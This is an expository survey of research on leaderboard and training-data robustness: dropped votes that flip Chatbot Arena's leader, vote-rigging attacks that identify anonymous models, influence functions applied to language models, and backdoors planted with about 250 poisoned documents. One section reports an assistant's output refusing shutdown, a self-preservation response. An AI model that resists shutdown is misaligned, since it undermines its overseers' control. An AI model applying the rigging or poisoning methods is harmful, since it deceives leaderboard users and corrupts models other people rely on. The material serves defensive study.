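A contamination fraction makes sense for a leaderboard built from votes because votes, unlike jailbreak attempts, have a natural total. The best-known such leaderboard for language models is Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The item is one vote, and the total is all the votes behind the ranking.

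### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each model i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A gap of 0 gives each side a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 0.1 gives the stronger model 52.5 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The platform chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Since only gaps matter, it fixes one model's score and measures the rest against it. It handles ties by counting every win twice and every tie as one win and one loss. (Developers also use this model when they train language models on human preferences, where corrupted votes do a different kind of damage.)

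Suppose there are only two models, and A has beaten B in 52 votes out of 100. The fitted gap is ln(52/48), or 0.080. Someone could put B ahead by dropping five of A's wins, which leaves A with 47 wins and B with 48. They could also reverse three of A's wins or add five wins for B.

### Searching for the votes that matter most

With dozens of models, the count is much harder to find. A set of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs, and refitting the scores for every pair would take 52 years at one second per refit.

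Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found a shortcut for the same problem in economics, where they wanted to know whether dropping a little data would change a study's conclusion. Their method, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, gives each observation a weight, 1 if it stays and 0 if it is dropped, and approximates the result as a linear function of the weights. Let ψₙ be the rate at which the result changes with the weight of observation n. Dropping a set of observations then lowers the result by roughly the sum of their ψ values, so they can find the most damaging set by sorting the observations by ψ and taking the largest, instead of refitting the model billions of times.

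These rates are influence functions. Multiplied by the number of observations, ψₙ is exactly Hampel's influence function evaluated at observation n. (Researchers use the same derivative to trace a neural network's behaviour to its training examples.)

In one of their cases, a Mexican study of small loans covering about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on household profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight. Removing the single most influential household changed the estimate to +0.40. Removing 15 households changed it to +7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, which would normally count as a statistically significant benefit.

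Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted the shortcut to leaderboards. They call a leaderboard top-k robust at level α if no one can change which models are in the top k by dropping at most a share α of the votes. The top k changes only when a model inside it falls below one outside it, so they test such pairs, starting with the two whose scores are closest. For a pair in which i leads j, the influence of vote n on the gap is

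ψₙ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ xₙ (yₙ − pₙ)

Here xₙ is a list with 1 for the first model in the vote, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, and eᵢ − eⱼ is the same kind of list for the pair under test. The matrix H measures how precisely all the votes together determine the scores. The last factor measures how unexpected the result was, where yₙ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is the probability of a win predicted from the scores. A vote therefore has the most influence when its result was unexpected and the match bears strongly on the gap between the pair's scores.

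Huang and colleagues drop the share α of votes whose removal they predict will shrink the gap most, refit the scores exactly, and check whether j now leads. If it doesn't, they go on to the next pair. A check on about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

For the two-model example, H reduces to 100 × 0.52 × 0.48 = 24.96, and each of A's wins has an influence of 0.48/24.96, or 0.0192. By the linear estimate, dropping four of A's wins leaves A ahead by 0.003, and dropping five puts B ahead. In fact, dropping four produces an exact tie, but the estimate is correct that it takes five to put B ahead.

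This is a search for a threshold breakdown point under deletion, with the threshold set where the two scores are equal. Huang and colleagues do not use that term, and Broderick and colleagues call the same share of the data the "Perturbation-Inducing Proportion". Ke and Avella Medina define the breakdown point for overwritten data, but they also describe Broderick's method and related methods as approximations to the maximum bias curve of the actual sample.

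### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues audited seven sets of votes on language models and, for comparison, two sets of sports results. Their Chatbot Arena data are a public set of 57,477 human votes, far fewer than the live leaderboard has collected. The other arenas collect votes on answers about images (Vision), answers that draw on web searches (Search) and web applications (WebDev). MT-bench uses 80 questions written for the benchmark.

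| Dataset | Judge | Fewest drops found to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | none | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
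| ATP tennis | none | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, lost both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes to much weaker models. One visitor had asked how to package Python code and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b. Another had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, the 45th-ranked model. Removing those two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview past GPT-4-1106-preview into first place. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which of the two was originally ahead, but it must have been GPT-4-1106-preview, since removing a model's defeats can't lower its score. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, it preferred GPT-4's both times.

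Other places on the leaderboard were as fragile. Dropping three votes changed the top five, and dropping just one changed the top ten or the top twenty. Changing the top three took the most dropped votes, at 29.

Huang and colleagues also dropped a random 1 per cent of the votes, 100 times. On eight of the nine datasets the leader never changed, but on Chatbot Arena's human votes it changed in 23 of the 100 trials. A random 1 per cent has only about one chance in 10,000 of including both of the votes just described, so dropping many other combinations must also change the leader, and the leader's margin must have been tiny.

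The platform also publishes a ranking that allows for sampling error. It recomputes the scores on random resamples of the votes to get a range for each model, and ranks one model below another only if their ranges do not overlap, so several models can share first place. Under this rule, bringing another model into the top group on Chatbot Arena took 29 dropped votes, which is far more than two but still only 0.05 per cent of the votes.

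### Why MT-bench held up better

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because expert judges, mostly graduate students, assessed answers to carefully designed questions, whereas visitors to the arenas bring their own prompts. Their results cast doubt on whether the experts made the difference, because with a language model as the judge, it still took 1.67 per cent of MT-bench's votes to change the leader, a larger share than on any of the arenas. The sports results also show that a ranking can be fragile without bad judges, since the result of a basketball game doesn't depend on votes.

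Small gaps between the top models are a more likely cause, and Huang and colleagues tested this. When they removed every match involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, the number of matches they had to drop to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it rose to 63. MT-bench compares only six models, so its second-placed model may be further behind the leader.

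Even 63 votes is only 0.1 per cent of Chatbot Arena's total, far below MT-bench's 2.74 per cent. The counts, 63 and 92, are much closer than the shares because the Chatbot Arena dataset is 17 times larger. Search Arena needs more dropped votes than MT-bench's machine-judged dataset (61 against 40), but they are a smaller share of its total. The count is more useful for assessing an attacker who has to fake each vote separately, while the share is more useful for a fault that affects a fixed proportion of votes, such as careless voting.

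Collecting more votes would not necessarily increase the share of votes that must be dropped to change a ranking. Broderick and colleagues show that this share depends on the size of the lead divided by the noise, where the noise is the lead's standard error multiplied by √N, and N is the number of votes. A lead is statistically significant if this ratio exceeds 1.96/√N, a threshold that falls as N grows and is 0.008 for 57,477 votes. But if the influence values follow a normal distribution, dropping the 1 per cent of votes that contribute most to the lead can overturn any lead with a ratio below about 0.027, however large N is. With 57,477 votes, a lead with a ratio of 0.015 would be 3.6 standard errors from zero, and dropping 1 per cent of the votes could still overturn it. On a larger leaderboard, an attacker does have to find more votes to make up the same 1 per cent.

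### What a failed search leaves open

Huang and colleagues confirmed every flip in the table by refitting the scores without the dropped votes and checking that the leader changed. As with any successful attack, the count is only an upper bound on the fewest votes whose removal would change the leader. Finding no flip does not show that the ranking is safe.

One reason is masking. Suppose two identical outliers make a regression line steep. Deleting either one barely changes the slope because the other still pulls on the line, but deleting both would make the line much less steep. A method that adds up the effects of separate deletions can miss such a pair. Recalculating the influences after each deletion helps, but Huang and colleagues did not do this because they only needed to show that fragile leaderboards exist.

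Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, used the same shortcut on gene data. They argue that if changing a result takes so many deletions that the linear estimate fails, the result is robust enough not to worry about. This argument covers large deletions, but masking can still hide small ones that would change the result.

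A second audit suggests how far such counts can be off. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also chose votes by their influence and refitted afterwards. On several datasets they needed more drops than Huang and colleagues to change the leader: 5 against 2 on Chatbot Arena, 24 against 17 on the basketball results, and 179 against 18 on WebDev Arena. Different treatment of ties might explain some of the gap, but not for basketball, which has no ties. Both teams used 109,892 games, so the later search probably missed a smaller set there. Oyarhoseini and colleagues label a leaderboard "robust" when their search finds no change within 5 per cent of the votes, so the label doesn't rule out a change that the search missed.

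Showing that no small set of votes can change the leaderboard requires a proof. Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi published a provable audit for linear regression in 2023, and others have followed. No one seems to have published an equivalent for Bradley–Terry rankings.

Simpler voting rules are easier to analyse. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) studies elections in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. It uses the name "Robustness Radius" for the problem of finding how many approvals someone must add, remove or swap to change the result. For the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their places on each ballot, *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) derives exactly how far the scores can move before the ranking changes. If Δ is the smallest gap between any two candidates' scores, the shortest change that alters the ranking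 moves those two scores towards each other by Δ/2 each, so its ℓ2 length is Δ/√2.

This norm-ball budget on the scores also implies a lower bound on the number of ballots a successful attack needs. The bound is Δ/√2 divided by the farthest that one ballot can move the Borda scores. A similar bound is harder to derive for Bradley–Terry scores, because how far one vote moves them depends on all the other votes.

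### Attackers who add votes

The audits do not assume an attacker. Someone outside the platform could not delete votes but could add them, though they would first have to work out which anonymous answer came from the model they wanted to promote. Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) show in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this is easy. They sent the same prompts to 22 models many times and trained a simple classifier on which words appeared in the answers. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised a target model more than 95 per cent of the time.

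They then simulated an attacker on about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for the target whenever the classifier detected it and otherwise abstained. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Near the bottom, where models have fewer votes, 381 attacker votes were enough to raise a model from 129th to 125th.

The 696 votes are 0.04 per cent of the total, about twelve times the share that Huang, Shen and colleagues had to drop. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but a higher figure makes sense. The auditors could pick the two most damaging votes from the whole record, whereas this attacker has to use whatever pairs come up and misidentifies some of the models. Because the attacker had to wait for the right pairs, casting the 696 votes took about 45,000 prompts.

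*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reduces this waste by voting in every match. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a loss for the model just above the target helps the target even when the target isn't in that match. In simulations on a similar set of past votes, 20,000 new votes raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own matches. The target still rose five or six places when it appeared in none of the new matches. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can improve a model's ranking.

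To replace the leader in a dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to reverse 3 votes, drop 5 or add 9. Reversing takes the fewest votes, as in the two-model example, because each reversal removes a win and adds a defeat. They also needed only nine extra votes when they chose which models met but let the higher-scoring model win every time. The choice of matches, which the platform controls, can therefore change the leader even if nobody votes dishonestly.

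Retiring a model can have a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and all its matches, which made up 6.2 per cent of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

### Raising the price of a vote

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues warned Chatbot Arena in August 2024, and Min and colleagues followed in September. The platform already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote, looked for malicious users and discarded votes where an answer revealed a model's name. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. The platform said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings.

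Most of these measures make votes more expensive. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack at

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + (cost of the classifier)

where N is the number of actions, m is the number the platform allows per account, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attack costs little more than the classifier, about $440. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the attacker who needed 45,000 prompts would have to obtain 450 accounts. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues also propose rejecting repeated prompts. The attacker would then need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, which comes to $99,000 for 45,000 prompts.

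Spotting dishonest voters by their choices is less reliable. An attacker can follow the published ranking in matches that don't matter to the attack to look like everyone else. Min and colleagues found that when an attacker cast about 20 per cent of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent, while the attacker's gain in rank shrank by less than 15 per cent. One remedy is to publish slightly wrong scores, which exposes anyone who copies them but gives honest readers a less accurate leaderboard.

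Min and colleagues also tried discarding any vote that went against a strong favourite. Their attacker still gained six or seven places under a strict version, which ignored upsets whenever the favourite's predicted chance of winning was above 70 per cent. The filter would probably also have deleted the two defeats by much weaker models that decided first place in the audit, so a defence against added votes can itself change the leader.

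None of the measures the platform had or was adding changes how the scores respond to a counted vote. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest making each vote more informative by asking voters how confident they are, removing prompts that don't separate good models from bad, and sending specialist questions to people qualified to judge them. These changes could make the ranking harder to overturn if the top models differ in quality, but otherwise the order at the top will stay fragile however good the votes are.

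## Influence functions applied to language models

The team that audited Chatbot Arena could check its influence estimates by dropping the votes and refitting the scores. The same check on a language model requires retraining it without some of its data, which costs too much to repeat for every document. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model. They are therefore an obvious candidate for measuring how much damage an attacker could do by poisoning (corrupting) a model's training data.

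### The formula, with one parameter

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, carried Hampel's idea over to trained networks. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on example z. Koh and Liang give one example a little extra weight ε and ask how fast some output f of the model changes as ε grows from zero. The answer is

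influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, the gradient of the example's loss, gives how fast that loss changes with each parameter. Extra weight on z pushes the parameters in the direction opposite to this gradient, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction, and the sharper the curve, the less a given push moves the parameters. Multiplying the push by the inverse of H gives the change in the parameters, and multiplying that by ∇f gives the change in the output. Deleting an example changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted effect of a deletion is the influence times −1/n.

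A model with one parameter, θ, predicts y as θx and has loss ½(y − θx)². Its training examples (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 5). The best θ is 2, and the Hessian is the average of x², which is 2.5. The prediction at x = 3, called f, is 6, and its gradient with respect to θ is 3. For the example (2, 5), the gradient of the loss is −x(y − θx) = −2, so the example's influence on f is −3 × (1/2.5) × (−2) = 2.4.

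Deleting (2, 5) should therefore lower the prediction by 2.4/4 = 0.6. Refitting without it actually lowers the prediction by 1, to 5. The estimate is poor because the deleted example is a large share of the data, one in four. With a hundred copies of each example, 400 in all, deleting one copy of (2, 5) should lower the prediction by 0.00600 and actually lowers it by 0.00602.

### Why large networks strain the formula

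The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters. A large network usually has many equally good sets, so changing the parameters in some directions doesn't change the loss, and the Hessian H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. At that point the loss can curve downwards in some directions, which makes the formula invalid. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle, since it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion parameters.

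The usual repair replaces H with G + λI. The Gauss–Newton matrix G treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values, which removes the downward curves. The damping term λI adds a little resistance in every direction. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that this repair also changes what the formula computes. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, the result is the exact influence for a different object, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. This is the θ that minimises

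(1/n) Σ D(new output on zᵢ, old output on zᵢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ stands for the finished parameters and D measures how far the model's output on each training example has moved. In words, someone takes the finished model and adjusts it to do better on z while disturbing everything else as little as possible. That is not the same as training a new model with z in the data from the start, which is what happens when an attacker plants a document on the web.

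Because G is so large, researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so it can handle each layer's block of G separately. Even one block can be huge. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block using two tables of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. These tables are small enough to break down into independent directions. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each direction and adds the damping.

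### Influence in a model with 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues, mainly at the AI company Anthropic and the University of Toronto, applied influence functions to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used EK-FAC on four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had tried before had 300 million. For most outputs, they scanned at least 10 million 512-token passages of training text and ranked them by influence.

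One of the outputs was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but were about colonial bishops or Israeli coalition politics. In the largest, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Larger models were influenced more by text with a related theme, even when the words differed. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases were in reverse order.

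The sizes of the influences matter more for a threat model. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. Influences above 0.1 (an 11 per cent rise) were rare, and no passage exceeded 1 for any of the eight outputs that Grosse and colleagues plotted. They concluded that many passages had contributed to each output. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary text, but it doesn't cover text that someone writes to do harm.

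Retraining large language models would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues compared their influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Their estimation method, EK-FAC, matched the PBRF about as well as a much slower standard method did. They left open how well the PBRF describes training.

### Do the estimates agree with retraining?

Koh and Liang trained a small network with 2,616 parameters to read handwritten digits, then removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and retrained. The changes in loss predicted by influence functions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes, even though the original training had not converged. However, each retraining started from the already trained parameters, so it was closer to the adjustment that the PBRF describes than to training from scratch.

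*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested a wider range of image networks. The influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on the training settings and the choice of test example. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of this fragility still unclear, and re-examined the experiments and metrics behind the finding in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023).

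The 2022 work on the PBRF had already attributed most of the error to non-unique optima and unfinished training. On this view, the estimates accurately measured a different quantity, which leaves open what a model would have learned from different data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

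Part of the difficulty is that the same dataset can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary randomly. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims to predict how a change in the data shifts the distribution of outputs across training runs. *MAGIC* (2025) instead fixes the randomness and differentiates through every step of a single run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC predicts the effect of removing training data nearly perfectly. This suggests that much of the fragility came from the shortcuts rather than from using a derivative. But MAGIC has to go forwards and backwards through all of training for each test example, and it works only if the training procedure is smooth.

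An attacker with more than one document needs to know their combined effect, which is usually estimated by adding up the influence of each document. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that such sums correlated well with the actual effects on several real datasets, although the errors were large. They also showed theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general.

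Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, made the test harder by building groups of similar examples and retraining from scratch without them. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from strong to almost zero. They then added a term for each pair of examples in a group, positive when the two push the model in similar directions and negative when they push it in opposite ones. This improved the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

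They also used influence to choose 13,534 of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average score over seven tasks was 57.3 when they chose the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 when they chose at random, and 66.9 when they accounted for interactions between examples. Choosing by individual influence did worse than choosing at random because highly influential examples tend to resemble one another.

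The best group for an attacker to choose may not be the highest-ranked points, because masking can hide influential groups just as it can hide decisive votes. In a five-point example from *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), removing three points together flattens a fitted line, but those three do not include the most influential single point. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that even a search that recalculates influence after each removal can fail in such cases.

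The linear datamodeling score, a common benchmark, would not reveal this weakness. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes it by comparing predicted and actual losses for models retrained on 100 subsets, each containing half the data. A method can do well on ordinary subsets like these and still miss the few that an attacker would look for.

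### Tracing what a model has learned to its sources

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether influence finds the text that taught a language model something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test items that only the fully trained model got right, they checked whether the ten most influential sentences came from the removed text. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent did. The best figure for the largest model was 35 per cent for facts and 30 per cent for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". A simple word-matching search scored 100 per cent on reflexives. Many of the influential sentences that were not from the removed text were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

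Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each fact from. When each fact came from a single document, EK-FAC ranked that document first 70 per cent of the time. When each fact came from 50 documents, only 45 per cent of them appeared in EK-FAC's top 50. The score of another method, TRAK, fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent with the same change, and to almost nothing when Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents that copied the wording of the test question.

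They traced much of the failure to the loss function. The standard loss has almost no gradient on words the model already predicts confidently, so the words that state the fact hardly count. Switching to a loss without this flaw and scoring each document by its top few words raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Defenders use the same kind of ranking. To find poisoned examples in the training data of summarisation models, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranks all examples by influence and treats the top 20 per cent as suspects. If Yu and colleagues' results apply here too, an attacker could make this search harder by spreading one message over many differently worded documents.

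### The worst example an attacker could write

All these studies rank examples that already exist. An attacker can write new ones, so the relevant measure is the gross-error sensitivity, the largest influence any possible example could have.

A ranking of existing examples gives only a lower bound on the gross-error sensitivity, as the one-parameter model shows. In that model, the influence of an example (x, y) on the prediction at x = 3 is 1.2x(y − 2x). None of the four training examples has an influence above 2.4 in size. If an attacker can choose any x from 0 to 2 and any y from 0 to 10, the largest possible influence is 14.4, at (2, 10), which is six times as large. If y has no limit, the influence is unbounded.

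For a language model, the maximum influence is always finite because the number of passages of a given length is finite. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁶ possible passages of 512 tokens, and Grosse and colleagues scanned about 10⁷, all natural text. The influences of those passages had a heavy tail, so a larger scan would probably have found larger values. No one seems to have published an estimate of the gross-error sensitivity of a language model.

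Research on attacks comes closer to a threat model, because it searches for harmful training examples instead of ranking existing ones. Koh and Liang used influence to alter the training images of a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. It was trained on 1,800 images and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 57 per cent of those 591, an invisible change to one training image was enough to flip the answer. Changing two training images was enough for 77 per cent, and changing ten was enough for all but one.

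In terms of robust statistics, which Koh and Liang don't use for this result, the threshold breakdown point was 1/1,800, the lowest possible value, for more than half of the test images. The attacker didn't need permission to replace an image outright. But Koh and Liang attacked each test image separately and trained only the last layer of the network, which suits influence functions unusually well. They also expected such attacks to become harder with more training data.

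Later work computes the gradient through all of training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used such gradients to choose poisons under Huber's contamination model and lowered a model's overall accuracy. The evidence for language models is weaker. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that Infusion, a 2026 attack that used influence to pick and alter training examples, changed behaviour reliably only in image models. That could mean that language models are harder to poison, or only that the influence estimates guiding the attack were poor.

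Attacks like these give a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) seeks an upper bound, assuming an attacker who knows everything about the training, including the order of the data.

### Small derivative, large effect

The main objection to using influence in a threat model is that the effect of a large or carefully coordinated change may be unrelated to the derivative.

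*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a version of this for Huber's contamination model. Suppose the output of interest is the model's average loss on clean data, and training has minimised it. The gradient of that loss is zero, so every example has zero influence on it, however harmful the example is. For a small contamination fraction ε, the damage then grows with the square of ε.

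In the one-parameter model, the average clean loss is 0.500. It rises to 0.503 if copies of the poison point (2, 10) make up 1 per cent of the data, and to 0.756 if they make up 10 per cent. The second increase is ninety times the first, and the influence function predicts no increase in either case. It is much more accurate for the single prediction at x = 3, which rises by 0.143 with 1 per cent of poison and by 1.36 with 10 per cent. The influence function gives 0.144 and 1.44. In this example, it estimates the effect of an attack on one chosen output well, but it can't detect a general loss of quality.

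Halder and colleagues also trained language models on data containing random poison. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly Cεᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length. The derivative at ε = 0 is zero if a is above 1 and infinite if a is below 1. Either way, a developer can't use it to estimate how much harm 1 per cent of poison would do. The poison was not designed to cause any particular behaviour, so these curves don't describe a targeted attack.

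Coordination makes the objection stronger. When planted examples all push a model the same way, the sum of their influences grows in proportion to their number, while Heo and colleagues' interaction term grows with the square of that number. Grosse and colleagues also expected influence functions to miss bigger changes, such as the formation of new circuits inside a network. A backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, could involve such a change. About 250 planted documents can be enough to create one, and multiplying a single document's influence by 250 would not necessarily have predicted it. A low influence score therefore can't certify that the data is safe, but a high one is still worth following up, because retraining can confirm that the attack works.

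## Backdoors planted in training data

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models and found that 250 planted documents created a backdoor whether a model learned from 6 billion or 260 billion tokens. Until then, researchers had usually stated how much data an attacker could plant as a percentage of the training data.

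### A budget of 0.1 per cent

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then uses much smaller, curated datasets to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Anyone can put text on the web, so an outsider is more likely to get text into the pretraining data than into the post-training data.

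Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, let such an outsider control 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them on clean data. Three attacks used a trigger, a string that the attacker later places in the prompt, to make the model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests. Another attack had no trigger and biased the model towards a product or a false fact. Every attack except the one meant to make the model comply with harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training, and the gibberish attack worked even with 0.001 per cent of the data.

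Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, so 0.1 per cent always meant 100 million tokens, and we can't tell from their results whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens matters. In practice, larger models get more data, and a common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, larger models are safer because the attacker needs more tokens. At 0.1 per cent, that is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 million for one with 13 billion.

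### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of planted documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data, and they trained each version three times with different random seeds.

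Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test this, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because a rise that large makes the text noticeably worse.

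With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every combination of model and data, but the attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000. The table compares this total with a budget of 0.1 per cent, for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
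|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

A budget of 0.1 per cent is about 29 times what the attack needed for the smallest model and about 620 times what it needed for the largest.

### Spreading the poison out

Training 72 models takes a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

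The amount of earlier clean training made little difference either. Souly and colleagues took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each one on batches containing only poisoned examples. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. With the same learning rate, all three copies had a strong backdoor after four batches.

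But four batches of 1,024 examples contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The behaviour was different from the gibberish attack, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Other tests also showed, though, that an attack needs more examples when they are packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, so extra examples in the same batch would be partly wasted. An attacker who scatters a few hundred documents across the web would rarely have two in one batch, so this probably wouldn't hinder the attack much.

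Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues followed it for at least 1,700 more batches and found that the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, though they had too few cases to say why. Clean training also quickly stopped some poisoned models from reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger. This helps the attacker, because those reactions might have given the backdoor away.

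### The same pattern in fine-tuning

An attacker may also reach the smaller datasets used after pretraining, for example as a contractor who writes some of the examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

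They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest.

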